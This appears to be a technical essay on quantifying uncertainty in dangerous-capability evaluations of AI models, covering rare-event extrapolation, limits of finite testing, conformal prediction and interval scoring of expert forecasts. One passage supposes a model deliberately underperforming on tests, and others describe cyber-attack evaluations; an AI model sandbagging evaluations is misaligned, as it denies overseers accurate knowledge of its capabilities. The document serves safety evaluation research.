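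A better test can provide stronger evidence of safety than more prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A passive set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results at a rate of 0.1% to lower the odds as much. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns would lower the odds less than that single failure. To learn how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe models, evaluators need to test it on a positive control, meaning a model known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeded on them.

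### Extrapolating to behaviours too rare to observe

Some harms are too rare to appear in any affordable number of runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, an upper limit of 1 in a billion requires three billion clean runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that it produces the harmful output, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than only recording whether it did. The model's token probabilities often give this number directly, even when it is one in a million.

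The method then extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls in a straight line:

ψ = −log(−log p)

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is that share. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives conditions under which this holds approximately. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to find the score that one prompt in n would exceed.

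Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The negative logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one sampled answer to each, would probably not have elicited the behavior.

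Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100,000 generated prompts for each and four Anthropic models. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried when forecasting the worst prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

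The direction of the error matters most for safety. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Used as upper limits, they would have had about 66% coverage, far short of 95%. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for their forecasts to future work. They tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, always with test and deployment prompts from the same source.

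Later work shows why the second of these restrictions matters. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They distinguish random noise, which tends to push the forecast up, from two errors that can push it down. The first is that the tail of the scores may bend away from a straight line, and the second is that deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. No forecaster can correct the second error if the common prompts contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, which used models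 of modest size.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) had more success with a related forecast, using 30% of 7,725 harmful queries to model the risk from the other 70%. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so a random split puts rewordings of the same question on both sides. This made the test easier than forecasting the risk from a new kind of attack.

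### From the tasks to the capability

All these limits concern a rate on some population of tasks, while a safety claim usually concerns a capability. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out when an evaluator can infer a capability from such a rate. This is possible for average performance if the evaluator knows the settings in which people will use the model. The number of tests needed depends on how much those settings overlap. If m settings have nothing in common, the evaluator must in effect test each one separately. If a single sample of tasks can represent them all reasonably well, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of m.

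Wu and colleagues prove that testing alone generally cannot establish a claim about every possible input. Suppose a system takes 40-bit strings as inputs, about 1.1 trillion in all, and either never errs or errs only on one unknown block of 1,000 consecutive inputs. A million tests have less than a one in a thousand chance of hitting the block. Even a simple system can behave this way, since two comparisons are enough to define the block. The proof covers Boolean circuits, and Wu and colleagues expect the same result for neural networks but have not shown it. Testing can be enough when the system has a known structure. For example, two different parity functions, which report whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones, disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will tell them apart.

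The same argument applies if the block contains dangerous outputs instead of errors. A zero-success limit bounds an average, so it still holds despite this result, but an average is the wrong quantity when an attacker can choose the inputs. One dangerous prompt in a billion hardly matters if users come across prompts at random, but it matters a lot if somebody finds it and posts it online.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) go further in criticizing upper limits, treating testing as a source of lower bounds on what a model can do. On this view, 300 failures with poor tools put a limit only on what the model does with poor tools. Kaur similarly argues that, without some assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on the rate of harm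 in use.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI warned against reading too much into the failure, because the model got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came before the industrial part. The model's performance on AISI's cyber ranges was also still improving when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Even a carefully calculated upper limit from the April runs would have applied only to the older version at that budget, and the failure was poor evidence about that version's ability to attack industrial systems.

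Supporters of upper limits can partly answer this by choosing tasks easier than the harmful act. Redwood Research allows for this by describing a test built from tasks similar to the dangerous ones or from easier components of them. If a model cannot do an easy component even with good tools, that is evidence that it cannot do the whole act. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how developers might argue that a system is safe, rates such tests as strong evidence only when the developer shows a large margin of safety, and gives GPT-2 as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument is much harder to make for a model that completes a 32-step attack on a corporate network, as Mythos Preview did in 3 of its 10 attempts in April, than it was for models that failed beginners' exercises.

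## Conformal prediction: intervals calibrated on past errors

Confidence intervals and upper limits account only for the errors included in their calculation. Conformal prediction instead uses a record of how far earlier forecasts missed, and makes the next interval wide enough to have contained most of those misses. According to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025), Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the method in the 1990s.

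Conformal prediction is attractive because the evaluator doesn't need to know why earlier forecasts missed. The recorded errors already include any effects of weak elicitation, new training methods or a badly chosen trend line, as often as they occurred. The method works with any forecaster, whether a formula or a committee, and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. A bad forecaster's intervals are wider than a good forecaster's but have the same coverage. As Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, anyone can check afterwards whether a new observation fell inside the predicted range.

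Suppose an evaluator has nine past cases in which one team tested a model and a better-resourced team later tested it on the same tasks. She could record how many points the second team gained in each case, then add the largest gain to the first team's score on the next model. If the new case resembles the old ones, the second team's score will be at or below that total at least 90% of the time. The added margin accounts for weak elicitation without requiring a theory of how elicitation works.

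### The split conformal algorithm

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which measures a forecaster's errors on different data from those used to build it. To make an interval with coverage 1 − α, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Fix the forecasting method, using data that play no further part.
2. Use it to forecast n other cases with known outcomes.
3. Record the size of each error, Rᵢ = |outcome − forecast|, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
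4. Compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number, and let q be the k-th smallest error.
5. Forecast the new case and report the forecast ± q.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain why conformal prediction achieves its coverage in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. If the new, still unknown error and the n past errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. In that case it is no larger than q, so the outcome lies inside the interval.

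Exchangeability means that reordering the cases doesn't change their joint probability. This is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next. The first step needs separate data because a formula's errors are usually smaller on the cases it was built on than on new ones.

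Setting data aside is a serious drawback when there are few cases. Full conformal prediction avoids this by refitting the forecaster once for every candidate value of the new outcome. Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that it often gives more precise intervals but takes far more computation. Bellotti and Zhao advise testing the coverage of any version of conformal prediction in practice, since the data may not be exchangeable and the software may contain mistakes.

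### Nine past forecasts

In an invented example, a forecaster has predicted the time horizons of nine AI models, and METR has since measured them. The errors, in doublings, were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6. An error of one doubling means that the measured horizon was twice or half the forecast.

For a 90% interval, k is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so q is the largest error, 1.6 doublings. If the forecast for the next model is 40 hours, the interval runs from 40/2^1.6 to 40 × 2^1.6, or about 13 to 121 hours. An 80% interval uses the eighth error, 1.1 doublings, and runs from about 19 to 86 hours.

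The width of the 90% interval depends entirely on the worst of the nine forecasts. If that forecast had missed by 2.5 doublings, the interval would run from 7 to 226 hours, however accurate the other eight were.

Nine past errors are too few for a finite 95% interval, which would need the tenth smallest of them. The new error has a 10% chance of being the largest of the ten, and the past errors contain no information about how large it would then be. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors, and a 99% interval at least 99. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) states that, in general, the permitted miss rate must be at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past errors. It also describes how to get a finite interval at lower miss rates, by fitting an extreme-value distribution to the errors and extending it past the largest one. Coverage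 then holds only approximately, for large samples and under further assumptions.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of nine errors that the forecaster might have had. A forecaster whose past errors happened to be small gets intervals that are too narrow until new errors enter the record. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) studied coverage given the errors the forecaster actually has. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that this coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution if the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

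With nine errors and k = 9, the probability that true coverage is below c is c⁹, because the largest error is that small only if all nine are. There is a 5% chance that true coverage is below about 72%, and a 39% chance that it is below 90%. With 99 past errors, that 72% figure rises to about 85%. A forecaster who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage needs 29 past errors and must use the largest. The same arithmetic applies to upper limits, where an evaluator needs 29 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 10%.

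Coverage is also an average over different kinds of releases. Suppose nine in ten releases are routine improvements and one in ten is a jump in capability. A method whose intervals contain every routine result and miss every jump has 90% coverage, but it fails on the releases that matter most for safety.

### Successive models are not exchangeable

Conformal prediction requires the forecaster's errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The models themselves don't have to be exchangeable, so time horizons can keep growing from one model to the next as long as the errors, measured in doublings, behave the same way throughout. There are good reasons to doubt that they do. A new training method can change the trend. Forecasts for models released close together are likely to miss in the same direction, and a forecast made two years ahead will usually miss by more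 than one made six months ahead.

Suppose the nine errors above occurred in the order listed, so that every forecast was worse than the one before. If the errors were exchangeable, the chance of that order would be 1 in 362,880. The algorithm ignores the order, so it would still give an interval of 13 to 121 hours, even though the next error looks likely to exceed 1.6 doublings.

Conformal prediction can fall far short of its target coverage when the population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested it with five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Against a target of 90%, coverage was between 80% and 98% on test data from the original dataset, but between 21% and 25% on patients from a different cohort. Haußmann and colleagues class such shifts as systematic error, which more data from the old conditions cannot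 remove.

Distance into the future is easier to handle, at least when the record is long. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), several conformal methods fell short of their 90% target. The method with the best interval scores was calibrated separately for each forecast distance, so the width of an interval three steps ahead depended only on past errors made three steps ahead. A forecaster with nine errors hardly has enough to divide them this way.

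### Giving recent errors more weight

Barber and colleagues let the evaluator give less weight to less relevant errors, such as old ones. Before seeing the data, she chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each past error. The unknown new error gets a weight of 1, so the total weight is 1 + Σwᵢ. She then sets q to the smallest past error such that past errors no larger than q have at least 1 − α of the total weight. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

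If, in the order listed, the five oldest of the nine errors have a weight of 0.2 each and the four newest have a weight of 1 each, the total weight is 6, including 1 for the new forecast. Errors up to 1.1 doublings account for only 67% of that total, so the 80% interval has to use 1.6 doublings. For a forecast of 40 hours, the interval becomes 13 to 121 hours instead of 19 to 86, because the recent errors are the large ones.

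Barber and colleagues also prove a limit on how much coverage the method can lose when exchangeability fails:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes if past error i and the new error swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the swap would always be detectable. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is 0, so no coverage is lost, whatever the weights.

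Suppose dᵢ is 0.6 for the five old errors and 0.1 for the four recent ones. With equal weights, the loss in coverage could be as much as (5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1)/10, or 34 percentage points. With the weights above, it is at most 17 points, so an 80% interval is guaranteed at least 63% coverage instead of 46%.

In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% over a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed roughly on target. But weighting reduces the effective amount of data, and AI forecasters have little to begin with. A 90% interval is finite only if the weights on past errors add up to at least 9, so with nine errors, lowering any weight makes the interval infinite. If the weights shrink by a fifth with each step into the past, they never add up to more than 4, so no number of past errors gives a finite 90% interval. If they shrink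 by a twentieth, 13 errors are enough.

A harder problem is that nobody knows the distances dᵢ for a model that doesn't exist yet. The bound converts an assumed amount of drift into a loss of coverage, but it doesn't predict the drift. An earlier approach, which Barber and colleagues credit to Tibshirani and others, calculates the weights from the data. It requires that the mix of inputs be the only thing that changes, while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For AI, the inputs might be a model's size and computing budget. A training method that gets more ability from the same budget would change that relationship.

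### Adjusting after every hit and miss

Gibbs and Candès make no attempt to describe the drift. Their adaptive method makes the intervals wider after a miss and slightly narrower after a hit. It keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which usually starts at the target α, and makes each conformal interval at level 1 − αₜ. Once the outcome is known, it updates the working rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it contained the outcome, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005 in their experiments. With a 10% target, a miss then lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, so nine hits cancel one miss.

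They tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, calibrating each interval on the previous 1,250 trading days. They highlighted four stocks where a fixed working rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over 500 trading days at a time, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

The method has a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the data, not even exchangeability. After T forecasts,

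|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

This guarantee is useful over thousands of trading days. For 20 AI releases, with a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is 0.905/0.1 = 9.05, or 905 percentage points. A miss rate can't differ from 10% by more than 90 points, so the guarantee rules out nothing. It first rules out some miss rates at the 202nd forecast, and it ensures a miss rate within five points of the target only after 3,620 forecasts.

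A larger step size gives a tighter guarantee but much less useful intervals. With a step size of 0.2, the miss rate over 20 forecasts can be at most 37.5%. But a single miss would lower the working rate from 10% to −8%, and the method gives an unlimited interval whenever the rate is negative. The guarantee holds partly because such an interval can never miss. It would take four of them to bring the rate back to zero, so a safety team that had just been surprised by one model would learn nothing from the intervals for the next four.

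Later methods reduce this trade-off. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the original method as highly sensitive to its step size and lists four successors that address the problem. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives bounds on one successor's coverage over shorter periods, under weaker assumptions than the original paper needed.

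*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has lucky and unlucky runs. Over 20 forecasts with a 10% miss rate, the expected number of misses is 2 and the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 20), or 1.3. To keep the count closer to 2 than chance would, a method must deliberately make some intervals too wide or too narrow. The paper shows that a method can guarantee long-run errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√T and still do about as well as split conformal prediction when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Any guarantee that shrinks faster makes coverage at individual steps worse. This applies to the fixed-step method, whose guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

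### Errors made while extrapolating

Forecasts about the next AI model usually extend beyond the existing data, to a later date or a larger computing budget. Errors within the range of the data are a poor guide to errors outside it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) addresses this problem for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) from its size and the amount of training. Researchers fit these formulas to cheap training runs and use them to predict the results of expensive ones.

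A common way to put a band around such a forecast is bootstrapping, which means resampling the training runs, refitting the curve each time and measuring how much the prediction moves. Bryant and Liu explain that this band is too narrow for a new observation, because it covers uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter of new runs around it. If 100 runs scatter around a constant level with a standard deviation of 10%, their average has a standard error of 1%. The bootstrap's 95% band is then about ±2%, and a new run will fall outside it more than 80% of the time. Adding runs makes the band even narrower. The band also leaves out any error from choosing the wrong formula, since the same formula is fitted to every resample.

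Bryant and Liu instead collect errors from many small extrapolations. They sort the runs by the variable of interest, such as computing budget, and fit the formula to the lowest 40%. They then predict the loss of each remaining run and record the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual loss. They keep raising the cutoff by 5 percentage points and repeating the process until the cutoff passes 85%. All the errors therefore come from extrapolating upwards, which the real forecast also requires.

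The band's upper and lower limits come from separate quantiles of these errors. If the formula usually predicts too high a loss, the band extends further below the forecast than above it. A 90% band that leaves 5% on each side needs at least 19 errors, compared with nine for a symmetrical band.

This is a sensible way to choose past errors, but it still relies on exchangeability. The next run has to be about as hard to predict from all the existing runs as the upper runs were from the lower ones. The procedure can also predict the same run from as many as ten different cuts, so the number of errors overstates the amount of evidence. It pools short extrapolations with long ones, which will make the band too narrow for the longest if errors grow with distance. Bryant and Liu show the bands for several datasets but report no measured coverage rate in their methods appendix.

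An evaluator could do the same with time horizons by sorting models by release date, fitting a trend to the oldest and recording its errors on the later ones. But these errors would all come from a single history. If progress sped up once, many of the errors would reflect that one change.

### Uses on capability evaluations

No published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to report a conformal interval. Even for ordinary benchmarks, earlier work on predicting untested models' scores gave only single numbers, according to *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. That paper derives its own prediction intervals from a fitted statistical model instead of past errors, so their coverage depends on that model being right.

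*SCALES* (2026) uses conformal prediction to put 90% intervals around predictions of how language models will score on qualities such as consistency. It divides each past error by the error expected for that kind of input, so that unfamiliar inputs get wider intervals. When its developers randomly changed 20%, 40% and 60% of the input features, the intervals widened as they should.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) applied a similar method to current AI models in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and built a method to predict the rest. Half of its predictions were within about 4.6 points of the true score, but some errors were much larger, so the 90% conformal intervals were about 27 points wide. A predicted score of 40% would have an interval of roughly 26% to 54%,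 which includes the 50% warning level in the invented cybersecurity test.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid ten scores on each of 23 benchmarks that had many known scores, and found that 80% intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores. The intervals' median width fell from 32 points to 23 as the number of known scores on the benchmark rose from 5 to 20.

But the hidden scores belonged to models that already had other benchmark scores in the table, often alongside closely related models, so this tested how well the method fills gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier, which is much closer to what a safety team needs. They reported the size of these errors but not the coverage. The median error was 9.2 points when they knew one of the new model's scores and 4.8 when they knew five. Both figures are slightly too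 low because they count the known scores as predictions with no error.

In another experiment relevant to exchangeability, they predicted the newest third of the models from either the oldest third or the middle third. The predictions from the oldest third were significantly worse. Errors therefore depend on how far apart in time the models are, so an interval calibrated on hidden scores from existing models could be too narrow for the next release.

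Dangerous-capability tests would make this harder, because evaluators replace them as models improve. Past errors in forecasting scores on OpenAI's older set of vulnerabilities, for example, may be a poor guide to errors on the newer set it built for Astra. Forecasters often have no record to calibrate on for the harms themselves, and they cannot collect nineteen past errors in forecasting how many people an AI-assisted pandemic would kill.

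## Expert forecasts judged by an interval scoring rule

If there are no data on an error, someone has to judge how large it might be. An evaluator may suspect that the model deliberately underperformed, or that a scaffold due out next month will double its score. A formula applied to the test results can't account for either possibility, and a record of past errors can't include new kinds of error. The evaluator can weigh these possibilities along with everything else she knows and give one range for the outcome.

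Developers already rely on this kind of judgement when company leaders decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but nobody can check those judgements unless they are written down. If each leader recorded an 80% interval for the score that a second team would get from the model, the retest would show whose intervals were too narrow. Under a suitable scoring rule, forecasters also do best by stating what they really believe.

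### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, here a penalty. Let S(P, Q) be the average penalty for reporting the probability distribution P when outcomes actually follow Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes Q can't lower her expected penalty by reporting anything else. The rule is strictly proper if every other report raises her expected penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, so its inequality is reversed. Most recent work uses penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

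### Width plus a charge for missing

For an interval from l to u with stated coverage 1 − α, the interval score is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For an 80% interval (α = 0.2), each point of width adds 1 to the penalty, and each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 10. For a 95% interval, each point outside adds 40.

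To see why this rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to raise the upper end of her interval by one small step. The extra width costs her one step for certain. If the outcome Y turns out to be higher still, she saves 2/α steps. Raising the upper end is therefore worthwhile as long as she thinks the probability of an outcome above it is more than α/2. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. In symbols, she minimises

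E = u − l + (2/α) E[max(Y − u, 0)] + (2/α) E[max(l − Y, 0)]

∂E/∂u = 1 − (2/α) P(Y > u) = 0, so P(Y > u) = α/2

∂E/∂l = −1 + (2/α) P(Y < l) = 0, so P(Y < l) = α/2

The expert's best report runs from her α/2 quantile to her 1 − α/2 quantile. For an 80% interval, this means she thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the lower end and a 10% chance of exceeding the upper end.

A safety team that wants only a 95% upper limit can score the upper end, u, alone. The score is u plus 20 times any amount by which the outcome exceeds u. By the same argument, the forecaster's best report is the value they think the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding.

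The interval score also reveals a fault that coverage and average width do not. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods for making 95% intervals, and all three had coverage very close to 95%. The method with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79 and an average penalty of 10.64, while another had an average width of 4.00 but an average penalty of only 9.55. The first method's intervals were narrower on average because they shrank to a point exactly when the outcome was hardest to predict, so some of its misses were very large.

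### Two forecasters and a retest

In the invented cybersecurity test, the model solved 30% of 40 tasks. Suppose two forecasters give 80% intervals for the model's score when a second team retests it on the same tasks. Forecaster A says 20% to 35%, and forecaster B says 10% to 55%.

| Retest score | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 45 |
| 50% | 15 + 10 × 15 = 165 | 45 |

A does better if the retest score is between 17% and 38%, and B does better outside that range. If the only possible scores were 30% and 50%, A would have the lower expected penalty as long as the chance of a 50% score was below one in five.

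In the earlier version of this example, the second team had a better scaffold and scored 55%. With that result, B's penalty would be 45 and A's would be 215. An 80% Wilson interval computed from the first test runs from about 22% to 40%, and its penalty would be about 169. B's penalty is lower than the Wilson interval's because she allowed for better elicitation. If the second team had scored 30% again, the Wilson interval would have had the lower penalty.

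A proper rule removes the incentive to misreport, but it can't give a forecaster knowledge that she lacks. Forecaster A may sincerely believe in her narrow interval, and professional forecasters are often overconfident in this way.

### The weighted interval score

One interval reveals little about the rest of a forecaster's beliefs. The weighted interval score combines her median m with K intervals at different levels:

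WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Here y is the outcome and ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) recommended the combined score for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States. Each team gave a median and 11 intervals, with stated coverage from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

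If A's median is 27% and B's is 30%, and we use only the 80% interval, a retest result of 30% gives A a weighted score of 2 and B a score of 3. A result of 50% gives A about 19 and B about 10.

The score also splits into the interval's width and penalties for predicting too low or too high, which helps explain why one forecaster beats another. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models whose intervals were about equally wide. Their average scores were 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points, and the difference came mostly from the penalties.

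The interval score penalizes a miss only in proportion to its size. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, is infinitely bad if that probability was zero. Bracher and colleagues preferred the milder interval score for COVID-19, but acknowledged that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate when a single misguided forecast has severe consequences, as could well be the case for dangerous capabilities. However, the logarithmic score requires a full probability distribution, and forecasters may be uncomfortable stating probabilities for very extreme outcomes.

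### Hours or doublings

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so it matters whether the organiser scores forecasts in hours or in doublings. Suppose the true value is 8 hours, and two forecasters gave 80% intervals of 2 to 4 hours and 16 to 32 hours. Each missed by one doubling. In hours, the penalty is 2 + 10 × 4 = 42 for the low forecast and 16 + 10 × 8 = 96 for the high one. In doublings, both penalties are 1 + 10 × 1 = 11.

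Scoring in hours thus penalizes forecasters less for underestimating a model than for overestimating it, although underestimating is the more dangerous mistake. It also lets the most capable models dominate the average, since a miss of one doubling is penalized far more at 100 hours than at 2. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue for also scoring epidemic forecasts on a logarithmic scale, for much the same reasons. When they rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 hub this way, the relative performance of the forecasting models changed considerably.

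Bracher and colleagues defend scoring forecasts of deaths on the raw scale, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should receive a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. That makes sense for a count of victims, but doublings are the better unit for a time horizon, because it isn't a count of harms and forecasts of it are mostly forecasts of a growth rate.

Scoring in doublings instead of hours doesn't change the honest answer, because the 90th percentile is the same forecast on both scales. But the organiser must convert the forecasts and outcomes before computing the score. Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of the finished score instead makes the rule improper, and in their simulated example overconfident models then scored best.

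### What could settle a forecast

Scoring these forecasts is difficult mainly because nobody observes a model's true capability. Epidemiologists have the same problem with the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. *Refining epidemiological forecasts with simple scoring rules* points out that such rules can assess only forecasts of observable quantities. Forecasters of AI capabilities therefore need to predict an observable substitute.

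A retest by another team is the quickest option. It can reveal weak elicitation by the first team, but if the second team's tools are also poor, the rule rewards forecasters who predicted that both teams would do badly. For yes-or-no questions, *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to correct scores when a test is unreliable but its error rates are known. Suppose a retest misses a real capability 30% of the time and never reports a false one, and a forecaster gives a 60% probability that the model has the capability. Under squared error, her penalty would be 0.16 if the model has it and 0.36 if it doesn't. Under the corrected rule, her penalty is about 0.074 if the retest finds the capability and 0.36 if it finds nothing. When the capability is real, her average penalty is 0.7 × 0.074 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.16, the same as if the truth were known.

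The error rates are hard to know. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project on the credibility of scientific claims, estimated them from all the participants' predictions across many questions. A safety team could instead estimate them by running the retest on models known to have the capability.

A second option is to use the best score that anyone achieves within a year of release. This allows for later tools, but it also depends on how many teams try and how much they spend. If nobody tries, the first score stands, and forecasters who expected no improvement appear correct even if more effort might have raised the score.

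In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The medians for experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and the public were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone who answered after that knew the final figure could hardly be lower, so a scored contest needs a cutoff before any such result comes out.

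A later wet-laboratory trial with 153 novices comes closest to the actual harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the trial's results. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Parry and colleagues then ranked the forecasters with a quantile scoring rule, using 12 questions resolved by the trial.

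Even a trial can understate what a model makes possible. An organiser of this trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that 40% never uploaded an image. The trial also doesn't measure the harm itself. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. Given that result, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Another trial could test whether novices reach 25%, but not whether 0.7% is the right probability if they do.

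Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing with another group's answer, so it can be used on questions that may never be settled. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which reciprocal scoring produced slightly less accurate answers than proper scoring, though the difference was not significant. But if both groups make the same mistake, their answers still agree and the method does not penalize them.

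### How a scheme might run

A scheme built around a retest could work like this:

1. The organiser specifies the model version, tasks, tools, computing budget and retest date, and decides what happens if the retest is cancelled.
2. She announces the scoring rule, the level of the intervals and the scale.
3. Forecasters read the first team's results and privately record a median, an interval and their reasons before the cutoff.
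4. The organiser gives decision-makers a combined interval, for example the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends.
5. A second team runs the retest without seeing the forecasts.
6. The organiser publishes every forecaster's score next to that of a simple formula, such as a Wilson interval at the same level.
7. Once there are enough outcomes, she gives more weight to forecasters with better scores, or widens everyone's intervals by conformal prediction.

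In the sixth step, she should subtract the formula's score instead of dividing by it. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores rescaled against a reference forecast are generally improper, even when the original rule is proper.

The people who resolve forecasting questions should not have a stake in the answers. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the staff member who resolved the questions and chose the scoring method for the previous year's contest says he stayed anonymous on its leaderboard. This removed the public credit for a good score, but when forecasts inform a safety decision, the people who resolve the questions should not submit forecasts at all.

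### Few outcomes, often linked

With only a few outcomes, the worse forecaster can easily get the better score. Suppose that forecasters A and B each repeat their own interval on every question, and each retest independently scores 30% with probability 0.7 and 50% with probability 0.3. A's expected penalty is 60 and B's is 45, so B is better. But A has the better score 70% of the time after one question, 25% after 12, and still 11% after 24.

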